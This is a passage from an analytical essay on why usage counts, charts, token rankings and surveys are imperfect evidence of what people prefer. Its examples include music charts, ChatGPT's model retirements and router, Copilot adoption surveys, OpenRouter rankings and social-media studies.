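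The new chart also had a selection effect. At first it covered about 40% of sales, almost all from large chains and discount stores. Critics complained that it left out the independent shops that sold newer acts and gave too much weight to the Midwest, where country is popular. The new sample could therefore explain part of country's jump. It works less well as an explanation for rap. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rock 'n' Roll Revolutionaries* (1991), the rap label Tommy Boy made 20% of its sales in small shops outside SoundScan's sample, yet rap did well on the new chart.

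Billboard didn't change its singles chart at the same time. That chart still relied on shop reports in September 1991, when the Los Angeles Times' *Hype, Hokey-Pokey and the Hot 100* reported a plan to combine scanned sales with electronic monitoring of radio play.

Radio stations, shops and concert promoters used the album chart to decide what to play, stock and book. Once they saw how well Brooks was selling, they had reason to promote him more. The first-week jump is therefore fairly good evidence of demand that the old reports had hidden, but country's later growth also reflects the new publicity.

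### Options that never get in

Sales scanning misses demand that shops don't have the stock to meet. When Nirvana's *Nevermind* took off in 1991, its label had pressed too few copies and shops struggled to keep it in stock. The copies that did sell still showed some of the demand. But if a gatekeeper never admits an option, its recorded use is zero no matter how many people would have liked it.

Sorensen cites figures that imply only about 10% of fiction manuscripts get published, and that put the odds against one submitted without an agent at 15,000 to one. Many of the rejected novels may be bad, but sales data can't confirm it. His comparison of listed and omitted bestsellers covers only books that were already on sale, and the Spotify comparisons cover only songs that some playlist included or a chart recorded. The 2023 Amazon study likewise covers only products that appeared in the results.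 This gap matters because Waldfogel found that about four fifths of the later change came from which products Amazon showed at all, rather than from moving the same products down.

When a gatekeeper promotes more items, researchers can see how some of those it previously left out perform. As Spotify's playlists grew between 2017 and 2020, the company tested proportionately more independent songs and found some worth promoting further. Those songs had an audience that the earlier playlists had not revealed. But Spotify chose them because it thought they were worth trying next, so their success is a poor guide to how the songs it still left out would perform.

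## Usage figures for AI assistants and models

OpenAI decides which models people can choose in ChatGPT and when to withdraw them. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o, which had been the default model for most ChatGPT users until August 2025. One of its reasons was that most use had shifted to the newer GPT-5.2, with only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). Most ChatGPT users had no way to choose GPT-4o, so the 0.1% figure does not show that nearly all of them preferred another model.

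### Who could choose GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) describes the user protests that followed. Within a day, chief executive Sam Altman promised to restore the model for Plus subscribers and to "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August it was back in the model menu for paying users. Free users didn't get it back because they had no such menu. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reports that the menu was still available only to paying subscribers in January 2026.

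A month after the 0.1% figure, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) gave ChatGPT more than 900 million weekly users, over 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million paying business users. If the 900 million includes all 59 million paying users, about 6.6% of users paid. Assuming all of them could select GPT-4o,

share among people able to choose it = 0.1% / 6.6% ≈ 1.5%.

That is about one person in 66 instead of one in 1,000. The exact figure depends on who had access and on how often paying users open ChatGPT.

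| Assumption | Users able to choose GPT-4o | Share of them who chose it each day |
|---|---|---|
| All paying users had access | 6.6% | 1.5% |
| Half of the consumer subscribers had a plan without it | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| All paying users had access and were twice as likely as free users to open ChatGPT on a given day | 12.3% | 0.8% |

The second row allows for ChatGPT Go, a cheap plan that OpenAI often groups with the free one. Altman said that all paid users would get GPT-4o back, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that only Plus, Pro and Team had the menu when GPT-5 came out. The proportion of one half is invented. The third row matters because "0.1% of users each day" most naturally means 0.1% of the people who opened ChatGPT that day, and subscribers probably open it more often than others. Because of rounding, 0.1% could also be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%.

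The number of people who used GPT-4o is equally uncertain. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, puts it at about 100,000, which is 0.1% of an estimated 100 million daily users. That estimate seems low for a product with 900 million weekly users, because it means only one in nine use it on a given day. If half did, 0.1% would be 450,000 people. A daily count also misses anyone who used GPT-4o only for a weekly writing session and something else on other days.

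On a typical day, at least 97% of the people who could have chosen GPT-4o didn't, so even the corrected figure of 2.6% suggests that few paying customers relied on it. But choosing it meant switching away from the default. Willison notes that when GPT-4o was the default, many users stayed with it and never came across a year's worth of improvements in other models. More people therefore used it when they got it automatically than when they had to select it. Goldin and Reck's method can't separate users' preferences from the effect of the default here, because OpenAI changed the other available models along with the default.

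The 0.1% figure understates how many people wanted GPT-4o, because it is a share of all users, most of whom couldn't select the model. It is still the right figure for some decisions. Maintaining an old model costs money, and a company deciding whether to keep one will reasonably ask how many customers the change would affect. OpenAI also gave other reasons for retiring GPT-4o: it had improved the warmth and creativity of its newer models in response to feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o, and it wanted to concentrate on the models most people use.

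User counts also don't measure how much people cared. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that during a podcast recording with Altman, the host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Some users tried to build their own version through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use its models and still offered GPT-4o. ChatGPT's figures wouldn't include this use. But strong attachment doesn't settle what these people would want on reflection. OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

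OpenAI used the same argument in May 2026, when it described the models o3 and GPT-4.5 as having "limited usage" and announced that it would retire them. At the time, only paying users could reach them, and only through a settings page.

### When software picks the model

GPT-5 launched with a router, a program that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Three days later, Altman said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025) interpreted the earlier figures as a sign that few people had used the old menu to switch from GPT-4o to a more capable model.

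With the router, the share of free users counted as using a reasoning model rose by more than six percentage points, to seven percent. The rise may reflect a hidden preference, if people wanted better answers but never thought of opening the menu. It could also have happened without anyone wanting a reasoning model, because the router could send a question to one without asking the person first. One such question a day was enough for a person to be counted, even if the wait annoyed them.

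The figures are also weak evidence of what the router itself did, because OpenAI changed several other things in the same few days.

| Date in August 2025 | Change |
|---|---|
| 7th | GPT-5 replaced the older reasoning models, and old chats with o3 reopened in its reasoning version, GPT-5 Thinking |
| 7th | Free users could send GPT-5 Thinking one message a day and Plus users 200 a week |
| 7th | The router broke for part of the day |
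| 8th | OpenAI adjusted how the router decided, said it would double Plus users' general GPT-5 limits and promised an easier way to request reasoning |
| 10th | OpenAI raised Plus users' limits on reasoning |

BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* gives the limits, and Willison (2025) reproduces the post in which Altman listed the changes of 8 August. TechRadar's *Sam Altman confirms ChatGPT Plus subscribers will have increased rate limit* reports the last change, which Altman announced on the same day as the 7% and 24% figures. The rollout was also still under way. GPT-5 had reached only 20% of paying users at one point on launch day, so the early figures may mix people who had the router with people who didn't.

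A broken router would lower the use of reasoning models, while higher limits and launch publicity would raise it. Plus users could also select GPT-5 Thinking themselves, and Willison notes that the AI commentator Ethan Mollick was already advising people to do so. The 24% includes both people who chose reasoning and people who got it automatically. On 13 August, OpenAI raised the Plus limit to 3,000 reasoning messages a week, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just got a big new upgrade*. This change came too late to explain Altman's figures, but it would affect any later comparison.

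In December 2025, OpenAI stopped routing questions for free users and Go subscribers, who would instead get the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could still select Thinking from a menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* say the company did this "to maximize choice". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argues that the company was counting on many of these users not checking which model they had.

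The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarises WIRED's reporting on the rollback. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience, according to their feedback. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer.

If the anonymous source is right, the fall in daily users is better evidence about preference than the 7%, because these people had experienced the router and responded by using ChatGPT less. But the report doesn't give the size of the fall. Even a large fall would show only that people disliked the combination of better answers and longer waits, and they might have welcomed the same answers in ten seconds.

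Cost also complicates the evidence, because reasoning models are more expensive to run. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, which could mean that paying users value careful answers more than free users do, or only that their subscriptions cover the cost.

The Decoder argues that OpenAI should teach people to wait for better answers, and that a button for cutting the reasoning short makes sense only as a way to increase engagement. But the button is also useful to someone who wants to know how long to boil an egg. The Decoder's stronger point is that many people don't know that the models differ, so their choice of the fast one may not be an informed preference.

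Comparing the use of reasoning before and after December would raise the same problem as in August. GPT-5.2 came out on the day the routing ended. A month earlier, OpenAI had given GPT-5.1 Instant some ability to reason about harder questions, so people could get reasoning without selecting a reasoning model. The user base was changing too. Go had expanded to 98 countries by the end of October, and in November OpenAI began offering eligible customers in India a free year of it.

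A record of which setting people chose can be misleading. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on an answer at some settings, because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". It also shortened the Extended setting by mistake, and didn't restore the old level until 4 February. For 25 days, people who selected Extended got less reasoning than they had asked for, and a log of their choices would not have shown this. OpenAI says it bases such adjustments on continuing experiments, which are a better method than comparing usage from one month to the next. But it doesn't explain in its notes whether "prefer" means that people rated the faster answers more highly, sent more messages or came back more often.

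### Assistants built into other products

The router changed which model people got inside a product they had already opened. Microsoft, Google and Meta can also build an assistant into an operating system, a search page or a messaging app, where people come across it without looking for one.

A count of users treats someone who opens an assistant once a month the same as someone who relies on it all day. This matters most when people have several assistants. Suppose an office of 100 people has assistant A in its email program, and each person tries it once a month. Half of them also open assistant B 20 times a month. A has twice as many users as B, although B is opened ten times as often.

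| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 100 | 50 |
| Sessions per month | 100 | 1,000 |

A has twice as many users as B, but B has ten times as many sessions, so both makers could claim to lead the market. We also can't turn the user counts into market shares that add up to 100%, because 50 people use both.

The figures that companies publish differ in their units as well, so a direct comparison is rarely possible.

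| Product | Published figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Over 900 million weekly active users | How much a person must do to count as active |
| Google's AI Overviews | Over 2.5 billion monthly active users | Whether people wanted the summary or read it |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 15 million paid seats | Whether the employees with seats use them |
| Microsoft's Copilot app for consumers | Daily users nearly tripled in a year | How many there were to begin with |

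The Microsoft figures come from a Windows Latest article on the company's quarterly results. A seat is a licence that an organisation buys for one worker, so the 15 million seats reflect what employers wanted. Microsoft also said that Microsoft 365 Copilot's daily users had grown tenfold in a year. This is more encouraging for the company, since a worker can leave a licence unused. But Microsoft didn't give the starting number, so the rise could have been from 100,000 daily users to a million, or from one million to ten million.

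Windows Latest attributes the growth of the consumer Copilot app to its being preinstalled on Windows 11. Preinstallation explains why many people have the app, but it can't explain the growth on its own if the app was also preinstalled the year before. In that case, either more people must have acquired Windows 11, or the app must have become more prominent or appealing.

According to the same article, Copilot accounts for about 1% of chatbot use on the web, compared with more than 65% for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini together. People generally have to choose to visit an assistant on the web, so this comparison depends less on preinstallation. But it is unfair to Copilot, because someone who likes Copilot and has it in Windows and Word has little reason to visit its website.

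Visits, sessions and time spent measure use more directly than the number of users does. OpenAI claims that ChatGPT has six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app, and four times the total time spent. If the rival is the same app in both comparisons and the measures cover the same use, an average ChatGPT session lasts about two thirds as long as one with the rival. People may be getting answers faster from ChatGPT, or they may find the other app more absorbing. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, longer sessions can leave users better or worse off.

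A more informative study would follow people who already use two assistants, and so know both, and record which one they open for the same kind of task. It would still have to exclude employees whose firm allows only one of them.

### WhatsApp and the App Store

Meta gave its own assistant a good position on WhatsApp and also changed the app's terms for business customers. According to European regulators, the new terms kept other companies from offering AI assistants there and left users with only Meta's chatbot.

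Meta later offered to let rivals back in for a fee. Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that the European Commission ordered Meta in June 2026 to restore access while an antitrust investigation continues. Competition commissioner Teresa Ribera said competitors couldn't sustain the fee and that some might have to leave the market before a slower investigation ended. Meta replied that the order lets OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it.

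According to Stan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*, Meta had five days to comply and said it would appeal. The order lasts until June 2029 or until the investigation ends, whichever comes first. The Commission published its full decision in October. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified excluding them, and that access for a fee was enough.

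ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users lend some support to Meta's argument that rivals don't need WhatsApp, though a smaller company might depend on it more. The number of people who used Meta AI on WhatsApp during the exclusion can't show that they preferred it to assistants that weren't available there. If the rivals return and attract many users, that will be evidence of demand that the earlier figures didn't capture. Low usage would be harder to interpret, because Meta still controls how prominently its own assistant appears.

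In August 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT in its App Store rankings. Apple denied this and called the store "fair and free of bias", according to LatestLY's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5 Update With New Modes* (2025). Later that month, Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas.

Either popularity or promotion could explain ChatGPT's position in the rankings, so the position doesn't show who is right. As with Spotify's playlists, there would be better evidence of promotion's effect if downloads rose when Apple featured an app and fell when it stopped. A comparison with Android could also help, although Google makes its own decisions about which apps to promote in the Android store. Even a neutral download chart would mostly reflect first choices, which people made before they knew how ChatGPT compared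 with Grok.

### Popularity measured in tokens

Charts that cover many companies' AI models can avoid some of these problems. OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models, publishes one of the most detailed popularity tables. Its main chart ranks models by tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. It counts both the tokens a model receives and those it produces, lists versions of a model separately, and leaves out requests that users keep private.

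*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, used records of this kind covering more than 100 trillion tokens. It acknowledges that the data reflect availability and price as well as preference, but it also calls the platform representative of how people use language models. That is doubtful, because a company that has settled on one model can buy it directly from the developer. OpenRouter is likely to attract people who want to compare models, switch between them or find a low price.

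The same study found that use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, jumped when developers released major new ones and stayed higher after the first few weeks. Aubakirova and colleagues interpret this as real use instead of brief experimentation. Lasting use is better evidence of what users want than a launch-week spike, but people may keep using a cheap model even if they would choose another at equal prices.

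Tokens measure the work a model does, which depends heavily on how developers use it. Suppose an AI agent completes a task in ten steps, adding 1,000 tokens at each step and sending the whole conversation back to the model every time. The model processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and so on, for a total of 55,000 tokens in a conversation 10,000 tokens long. A reasoning model's internal reasoning also counts, so a model can rank higher on the chart because it needs twice as much reasoning to reach the same answer.

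OpenRouter warns that none of its rankings measures users or spending. It adds that models differ in how much they write and how they divide text into tokens, so a higher total doesn't show that a model is better for a task.

Growth in tokens is also a poor measure of growth in the number of users. Aubakirova and colleagues counted 14.4 trillion tokens for all of the Chinese company DeepSeek's open-weight models between November 2024 and November 2025. In one week in late October 2026, one version of a DeepSeek model processed 35.4 trillion.

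### Free models and unnamed models

A free model can rise quickly in OpenRouter's table. In the same week of October 2026, the free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash ranked fourth with 12.6 trillion tokens, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its traffic had grown more than tenfold since the week before.

The daily figures suggest how much of this depended on the price. The free version averaged 1.8 trillion tokens a day over the week but fell out of the top ten on the last day, so it must have processed fewer than the tenth-place model's 625 billion. The paid version was ninth that day with 678 billion. Together, the two versions therefore processed at least a third fewer tokens than their combined daily average for the week. The top DeepSeek model and GPT-6 Luna were both busier than usual that day, so the drop wasn't simply due to low overall demand.

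The most likely explanation is that the free offer was ending, though no reason is given in the tables and one day of data is weak evidence. If so, the paid version's traffic is a better sign of what people thought the model was worth. Some who left may have liked the model but found another free one that was good enough.

A model called Space Bunny Alpha, whose developer is listed only as "stealth", ranked third in the monthly table with 46.9 trillion tokens over 30 days, or about 11 trillion in an average week. In the most recent week it was outside the top ten, so it processed less than 5.2 trillion. Developers use anonymous entries like this to test models before launch, and have often offered them free.

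Usage of an anonymous model such as Space Bunny Alpha has one advantage as evidence, because nobody can choose it out of loyalty to a famous company. But people may try it out of curiosity or because its price is low. When its developer launches it under another name, the old entry will lose its traffic even if every user stays with the model. Labels can also split one model's usage across entries. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash ranked second in the weekly table, behind the October version of the same model, and the two entries totaled 52.8 trillion tokens.

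### Counting requests instead

OpenRouter also counts requests, and models rank differently by that measure. The next table compares the weekly ranking by tokens with the number of requests in the group OpenRouter labels as having a 10,000-token context, meaning relatively short inputs. The request rankings cover only named models, and the periods for tokens and requests overlap but aren't identical.

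| Model | Rank by tokens | Rank by shorter requests | Shorter requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 1 | 6 | 215 million |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2 | 7 | 201 million |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3 | 2 | 406 million |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash (free) | 4 | outside the top 9 | not listed |
| GPT-6 Luna | joint 5 | 3 | 267 million |
| Jev 1.13 | outside the top 10 | 1 | 603 million |

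Jev 1.13 received more of these requests than any other named model, yet it isn't in the top ten by tokens. One developer's program could have sent many of the requests, so the model's lead doesn't mean more people chose it.

Counting requests instead of tokens also changes the order of companies. In OpenRouter's figures for the week beginning 19 October, DeepSeek had 26.5% of all text requests, so it led by both measures. OpenAI had 18.5% and the Chinese company Tencent 1.8%, although GPT-6 Luna and Tencent's Hy4 preview had each processed about 9 trillion tokens. OpenAI's share includes its other models, which explains part of the difference. MiniMax had 2% of requests, although its free model ranked fourth.

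Request counts aren't neutral either, because a task split into ten small requests counts ten times as much as the same task sent in one large request. Spending would show more about what people are willing to give up for a model, but it would give more weight to expensive models and those that large companies buy. Whichever measure is used, a developer usually picks the model, and the people who use the app may not know which model it runs on.

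Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, publishes download counts, but these don't reliably measure how much a model is used. A testing program that fetches the same model every night can add hundreds of downloads a year, while a company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers. The counts also miss nearly all use of models whose developers don't release them for download.

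### Demand that limits hide

Developers restrict some models to certain customers, so low use of a restricted model is weak evidence of how many people want it. For example, OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind to life sciences laboratories, but only users it has approved can access the model.

Ordinary subscription plans create the same difficulty on a larger scale. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, only Pro, Business and Enterprise customers can use GPT-6 Pro in ordinary chats. It runs on GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model. People on the free and Go plans get a model from the cheaper Luna line and can't switch to Sol, the more capable line that most paying users get in ordinary chats. If OpenAI ranked ChatGPT's models by number of users, Luna would probably come first because so few users pay. Where employers provide ChatGPT, an administrator may also decide which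 models staff can select.

Limits also distort usage figures for people who do have access. When customers on the $200 Pro plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically switches them to an older model. Suppose the allowance were 20 messages and a customer wanted to send GPT-6 Pro 50. The log would show 20 messages to GPT-6 Pro and 30 to the older model, as if she preferred the older one. Any further messages she wanted to send to GPT-6 Pro would also be counted as use of the older model.

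Free users had a similar limit when GPT-5 came out. After ten messages in five hours, ChatGPT moved them to a smaller version, GPT-5 mini. Heavy demand for GPT-5 therefore increased the recorded use of GPT-5 mini.

GPT-6 Astra is not in OpenRouter's top ten, and the ranking can't show whether this is because of its price, limits on access or a lack of interest. To learn more, an analyst would need to know how many people applied for access, how many reached their limit and how many then tried to continue. Prices can also help. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a $500-a-month plan that includes a faster version of Astra. When people pay for it themselves, that is strong evidence that they want what it offers, but an analyst would have to compare it with cheaper plans to tell how much they value the speed and how much the larger allowance.

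## Surveys and other stated preferences

A company can also ask its users what they want. Economists call the answer a stated preference, as opposed to a preference inferred from what people do. Comparing the two is most useful when both come from the same people, because then a gap between them can't be due to surveying a different group.

### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

In early 2023, Twitter (now X) ordered its main feed by predicting which posts a user would engage with, for example by replying, reposting or lingering. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this feed than with one that showed the newest posts from accounts they followed, so judging by use, they preferred the engagement feed.

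In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American users about individual posts. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each person's engagement feed while hiding them from view, and the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered yes, no or indifferent when asked whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

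On average, they rated the engagement feed's posts only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest-first feed's. On a scale where "yes" is 1, "indifferent" is 0 and "no" is −1, that is equivalent to moving at most six posts in every hundred up by one step. They rated the engagement feed's political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest-first feed's, and those posts also expressed far more anger.

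Time spent and ratings have different units, so we can't say how much higher we should have expected ratings to be given the extra time. The conflict is clearer for the political posts, which Twitter's software chose based on predicted engagement. Users wanted these posts less than the political posts they would have seen without the software.

People's survey answers may differ from their behavior because they act on impulse, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. Someone may reply furiously to a post she would rather not have seen. But people may also give survey answers that sound respectable, and someone who enjoys a political row may not want to admit it.

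Milli and colleagues also reordered each person's posts by that person's own answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Some people would defend that feed on reflection and others would be embarrassed by it, but quick answers about some twenty posts in a row don't show how a given person would judge it.

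The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 election survey, and the study captured each feed at a single moment. The newest-first feed was also not a perfectly neutral comparison, because Twitter's earlier recommendations had influenced whom people followed.

### When everybody else uses the product

How much people use a product can also differ from how much they value it without any lapse of self-control. In experiments reported in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks.

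The researchers used a procedure that rewards honest answers. Each student states the lowest payment she would accept, and a computer draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her figure, she receives the offer and deactivates the app. Otherwise she keeps the app and receives no payment. Suppose four weeks of TikTok are worth $40 to her. If she claims to need $60, she misses a $50 offer she would have liked. If she says $20, she may have to give up the app for $30. According to the study's trial registry entry (Bursztyn 2025), a lottery selected some students to deactivate for real.

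The students also said how much they would need to be paid to leave if the other participants at their university were being paid to leave too. Finally, they valued an option in which all participants, including themselves, deactivated together. The researchers told them this would happen if two thirds of students at their university signed up.

| Average valuation among active users | TikTok | Instagram |
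|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave while others stay | $59 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave if other participants leave too | $40 | $36 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants to leave together | $28 | $10 |

The first measure implies that 93% of TikTok users and 86% of Instagram users benefited from the app, while the last implies that 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users were worse off because it existed.

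These answers don't contradict each other. Let u be the value of using TikTok while others use it, and n the value of staying off it while others use it, both compared with a world without TikTok. The first question measures u − n and the last measures u. For the average user,

u = −$28 and u − n = $59, so n = −$87.

Compared with a world without TikTok, the average student who uses it is $28 worse off, but she would be $87 worse off if she alone left, so she stays. Students without a TikTok account would pay $67 on average to have other students deactivate theirs, which is consistent with this explanation. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked active users why they stayed, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

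This weakens the argument that people would leave a product if it did them no good. If a student leaves TikTok, her friends will still be using it, which is different from TikTok not existing.

The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps to check whether the students disliked technology companies in general or wanted everyone to look at their phones less. People placed a large positive value on map apps even when everyone would lose them together. This doesn't exclude a more specific motive. A student may think TikTok is bad for other students and pay for their sake, in which case her answer isn't only about her own welfare.

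Participants also found the collective deactivation less believable than the individual one. In the Instagram study, they put its chance at about 45%, though those who thought it more likely gave even more negative valuations. The dollar figures come from the 2023 draft, but the abstract of the published version, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), reports the same reversal from positive to negative valuations.

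### Surveys about Copilot

Commercial researchers have run many surveys about AI assistants. Microsoft's Copilot is a useful case because many people get it with Windows or Office.

The Wall Street Journal's *Microsoft’s pivotal AI product is running into big problems* reported in February 2026 that the share of Copilot subscribers who used it as their main assistant had fallen from 18.8% to 11.5% in about six months. The figures came from a survey of more than 150,000 Americans by the market research firm Recon Analytics. TechFinitive's *Microsoft is pushing Copilot AI hard; figures suggest users are less convinced* gives the same percentages but describes them as shares of all AI chatbot subscribers.

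In the first version, almost nine in ten people with a Copilot subscription mainly use something else. In the second, Copilot has a small and shrinking share of the subscription market, and its own subscribers may be happy with it. The second seems more likely, because *Platform vs. Point Solution* (Sneider, 2026), a consultant's summary of Recon's research, calls the figures Copilot's "paid market share". If so, Copilot's share could have fallen without anyone abandoning it. For example, if the total number of subscribers had grown by 63%, the number with Copilot as their main assistant would have stayed the same.

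Another of Recon's results is more informative because it covers employees who had access to several assistants, so unequal access can't explain their choices. According to Sneider, 76% of those with both ChatGPT and Copilot chose ChatGPT, and 18% chose Copilot. Among those who also had Gemini, 70% chose ChatGPT, 18% Gemini and 8% Copilot. Familiarity could explain part of ChatGPT's lead, since many employees probably knew it before their employer gave them Copilot.

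In weekly surveys from June to September 2026, Recon Analytics asked 31,569 American AI users whether they had changed their main assistant in the previous three months, and 18 per cent had. Among the switchers who named both assistants, 496 left Copilot and 388 moved to it. Amazon's Alexa+ and Meta AI, which also come built into products people already own, lost more users than they gained. Gemini, which Google builds into Android and Chrome, gained slightly more than it lost.

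Of the people who had changed their favorite assistant and answered a follow-up question, about 90% still used their previous favorite. A count of users would therefore barely reflect the change in preference.

The share of switchers who choose an assistant depends partly on how many users its rival had to begin with, so it isn't a direct measure of preference. Of the people who moved between ChatGPT and Claude, 63% chose Claude. But about 45% of Recon's respondents named ChatGPT as their main assistant and only 4% named Claude, so ChatGPT had roughly eleven times as many users who could leave. If users of both had switched at the same rate, more than 90% of these moves would have been to Claude. A Claude user was therefore six or seven times as likely to move to ChatGPT as a ChatGPT user was to move to Claude. That doesn't prove ChatGPT is better either, since people who have recently taken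 up a less common assistant may just like trying new ones.

### Assistants from work and assistants at home

PYMNTS's *The AI You’re Given vs. the AI You Chose* compares the assistants employers supply with the ones people use in their own time. PYMNTS, a trade publication that offers its research team to business partners, surveyed 2,663 American consumers in April 2026. Of those whose employer provided an assistant, 78% also used it for personal tasks.

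The article concludes that only about one in three people pick Copilot "given the choice". It bases this on the 33% of iPhone users and 40% of Android users who had used Copilot in the past year. But past use isn't a free choice, because it also depends on which phone and computer a person has and which assistants she has heard of.

PYMNTS also estimates how much using an assistant at work increases its use at home. The increase is largest for Copilot, at 10 percentage points, compared with 4 for ChatGPT. Workers were not randomly assigned to assistants, so those who use Copilot at work may differ from everyone else in other ways. ChatGPT's home use also had less room to grow, because most people who used it at work would have used it at home anyway.

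The same research put ChatGPT ahead on one question and Claude ahead on another. For every kind of personal task in the survey, more people named ChatGPT than any other assistant as the most helpful. Yet PYMNTS's *Employees Say Claude Is the AI They Can’t Work Without* reports that 81% of workers who use Claude consider AI essential to their job or a significant boost to their productivity, compared with 71% of ChatGPT's users. The first question favours a product that many people know, while the second favours a small one whose users have sought it out. The workers also seem to have been judging AI in general, so someone who uses both Claude and ChatGPT might have been thinking mainly of ChatGPT.

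Morning Consult's *Microsoft Copilot Is at a Make-or-Break Moment* (2026) reports that 57% of American AI users had heard of Copilot and 21% actively used it. So 36% of those who had heard of Copilot used it, compared with about 57% for ChatGPT and Gemini. Around a quarter of AI users over 45 used Copilot, compared with 16% of those under 35. Morning Consult attributes the older users' loyalty to encountering Copilot at work or on Windows, which is plausible, but older users may also like Copilot.

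Use among people with postgraduate degrees fell from 37% to 22% between survey rounds, which Morning Consult interprets as educated users leaving for Claude. Its memo gives no sample sizes. If only 60 postgraduates answered each time, a 15-point change would be within the margin of error. Morning Consult also uses the memo to advertise the tracking service behind it, so it benefits from reporting a dramatic change.

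### Who answers, and what they know

The winner of a survey can depend on who takes part. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) covers American adults in general. For *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 2,021 adults from a panel recruited by sampling postal addresses, which limits self-selection. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* covers business decision makers. Most respondents to a December poll by Blind, an anonymous forum for professionals, were software engineers, according to The American Bazaar.

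| Who answered | What they reported | Leading assistant |
|---|---|---|
| American adults | Chatbots they ever use | ChatGPT (44%) |
| Users with paid access | The paid service they use | Copilot |
| Business decision makers | Platforms their organisation approves or uses | Copilot |
| Mostly software engineers | Main AI tool at work | Claude (31.7%) |

All four results could be accurate. In Pew's survey, only 6% of adults used Claude, but software engineers are a small part of the population and use assistants for different work. Epoch AI thinks Copilot leads in paid use probably because Microsoft bundles it with office software, which employers often pay for.

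Even in a representative sample, people can name only the products they know, and placement affects which products they know. Their opinions can also change with experience, as the Google users' view of Bing did.

People may also answer a survey question to express an attitude. In August 2026, Recon Analytics asked 6,255 American adults how news about AI data centres had affected their use of AI, and 23.8% said it had made them use AI less or stop. But only 3% of those asked said their use had fallen in the past three months. Among those whose use had risen, 22% also said the news had made them use AI less. Of the 489 people who claimed to have stopped because of data centres, 43% also reported never using AI. A few of the others may have meant that they would have used AI more without the news, but most were probably expressing their opinion of data centres.

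### Protests and public votes

Participants in a petition, a protest or an open vote select themselves, and people with strong feelings are more likely to take part. In a survey, the researcher at least decides whom to approach.

DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promotes itself on privacy, held a public vote in 2026 on whether people wanted AI in search. Suppose that 30% of people oppose it, and that opponents are ten times as likely to vote as everyone else. They will cast

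(0.3 × 10) / (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1) = 81% of the votes.

A million more votes would leave the figure at 81%. DuckDuckGo's followers were probably also unusual, because most had already rejected Google's default.

The campaign to keep GPT-4o was also a poor measure of how many people wanted the model, because users who didn't mind losing it had no reason to write to anyone. Still, the campaign was good evidence that some users badly wanted to keep the model, which the 0.1% figure didn't show.

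### Better ways to ask

A better study would have people try the alternatives before asking them to choose, as the paid Bing trial did. Researchers could offer a random group of ChatGPT users money to use Copilot for a month. Once the payments stopped, they would let everyone who received the offer, including those who refused it, choose either product with equal ease. Running the same trial with Copilot users trying ChatGPT would help separate preference from habit.

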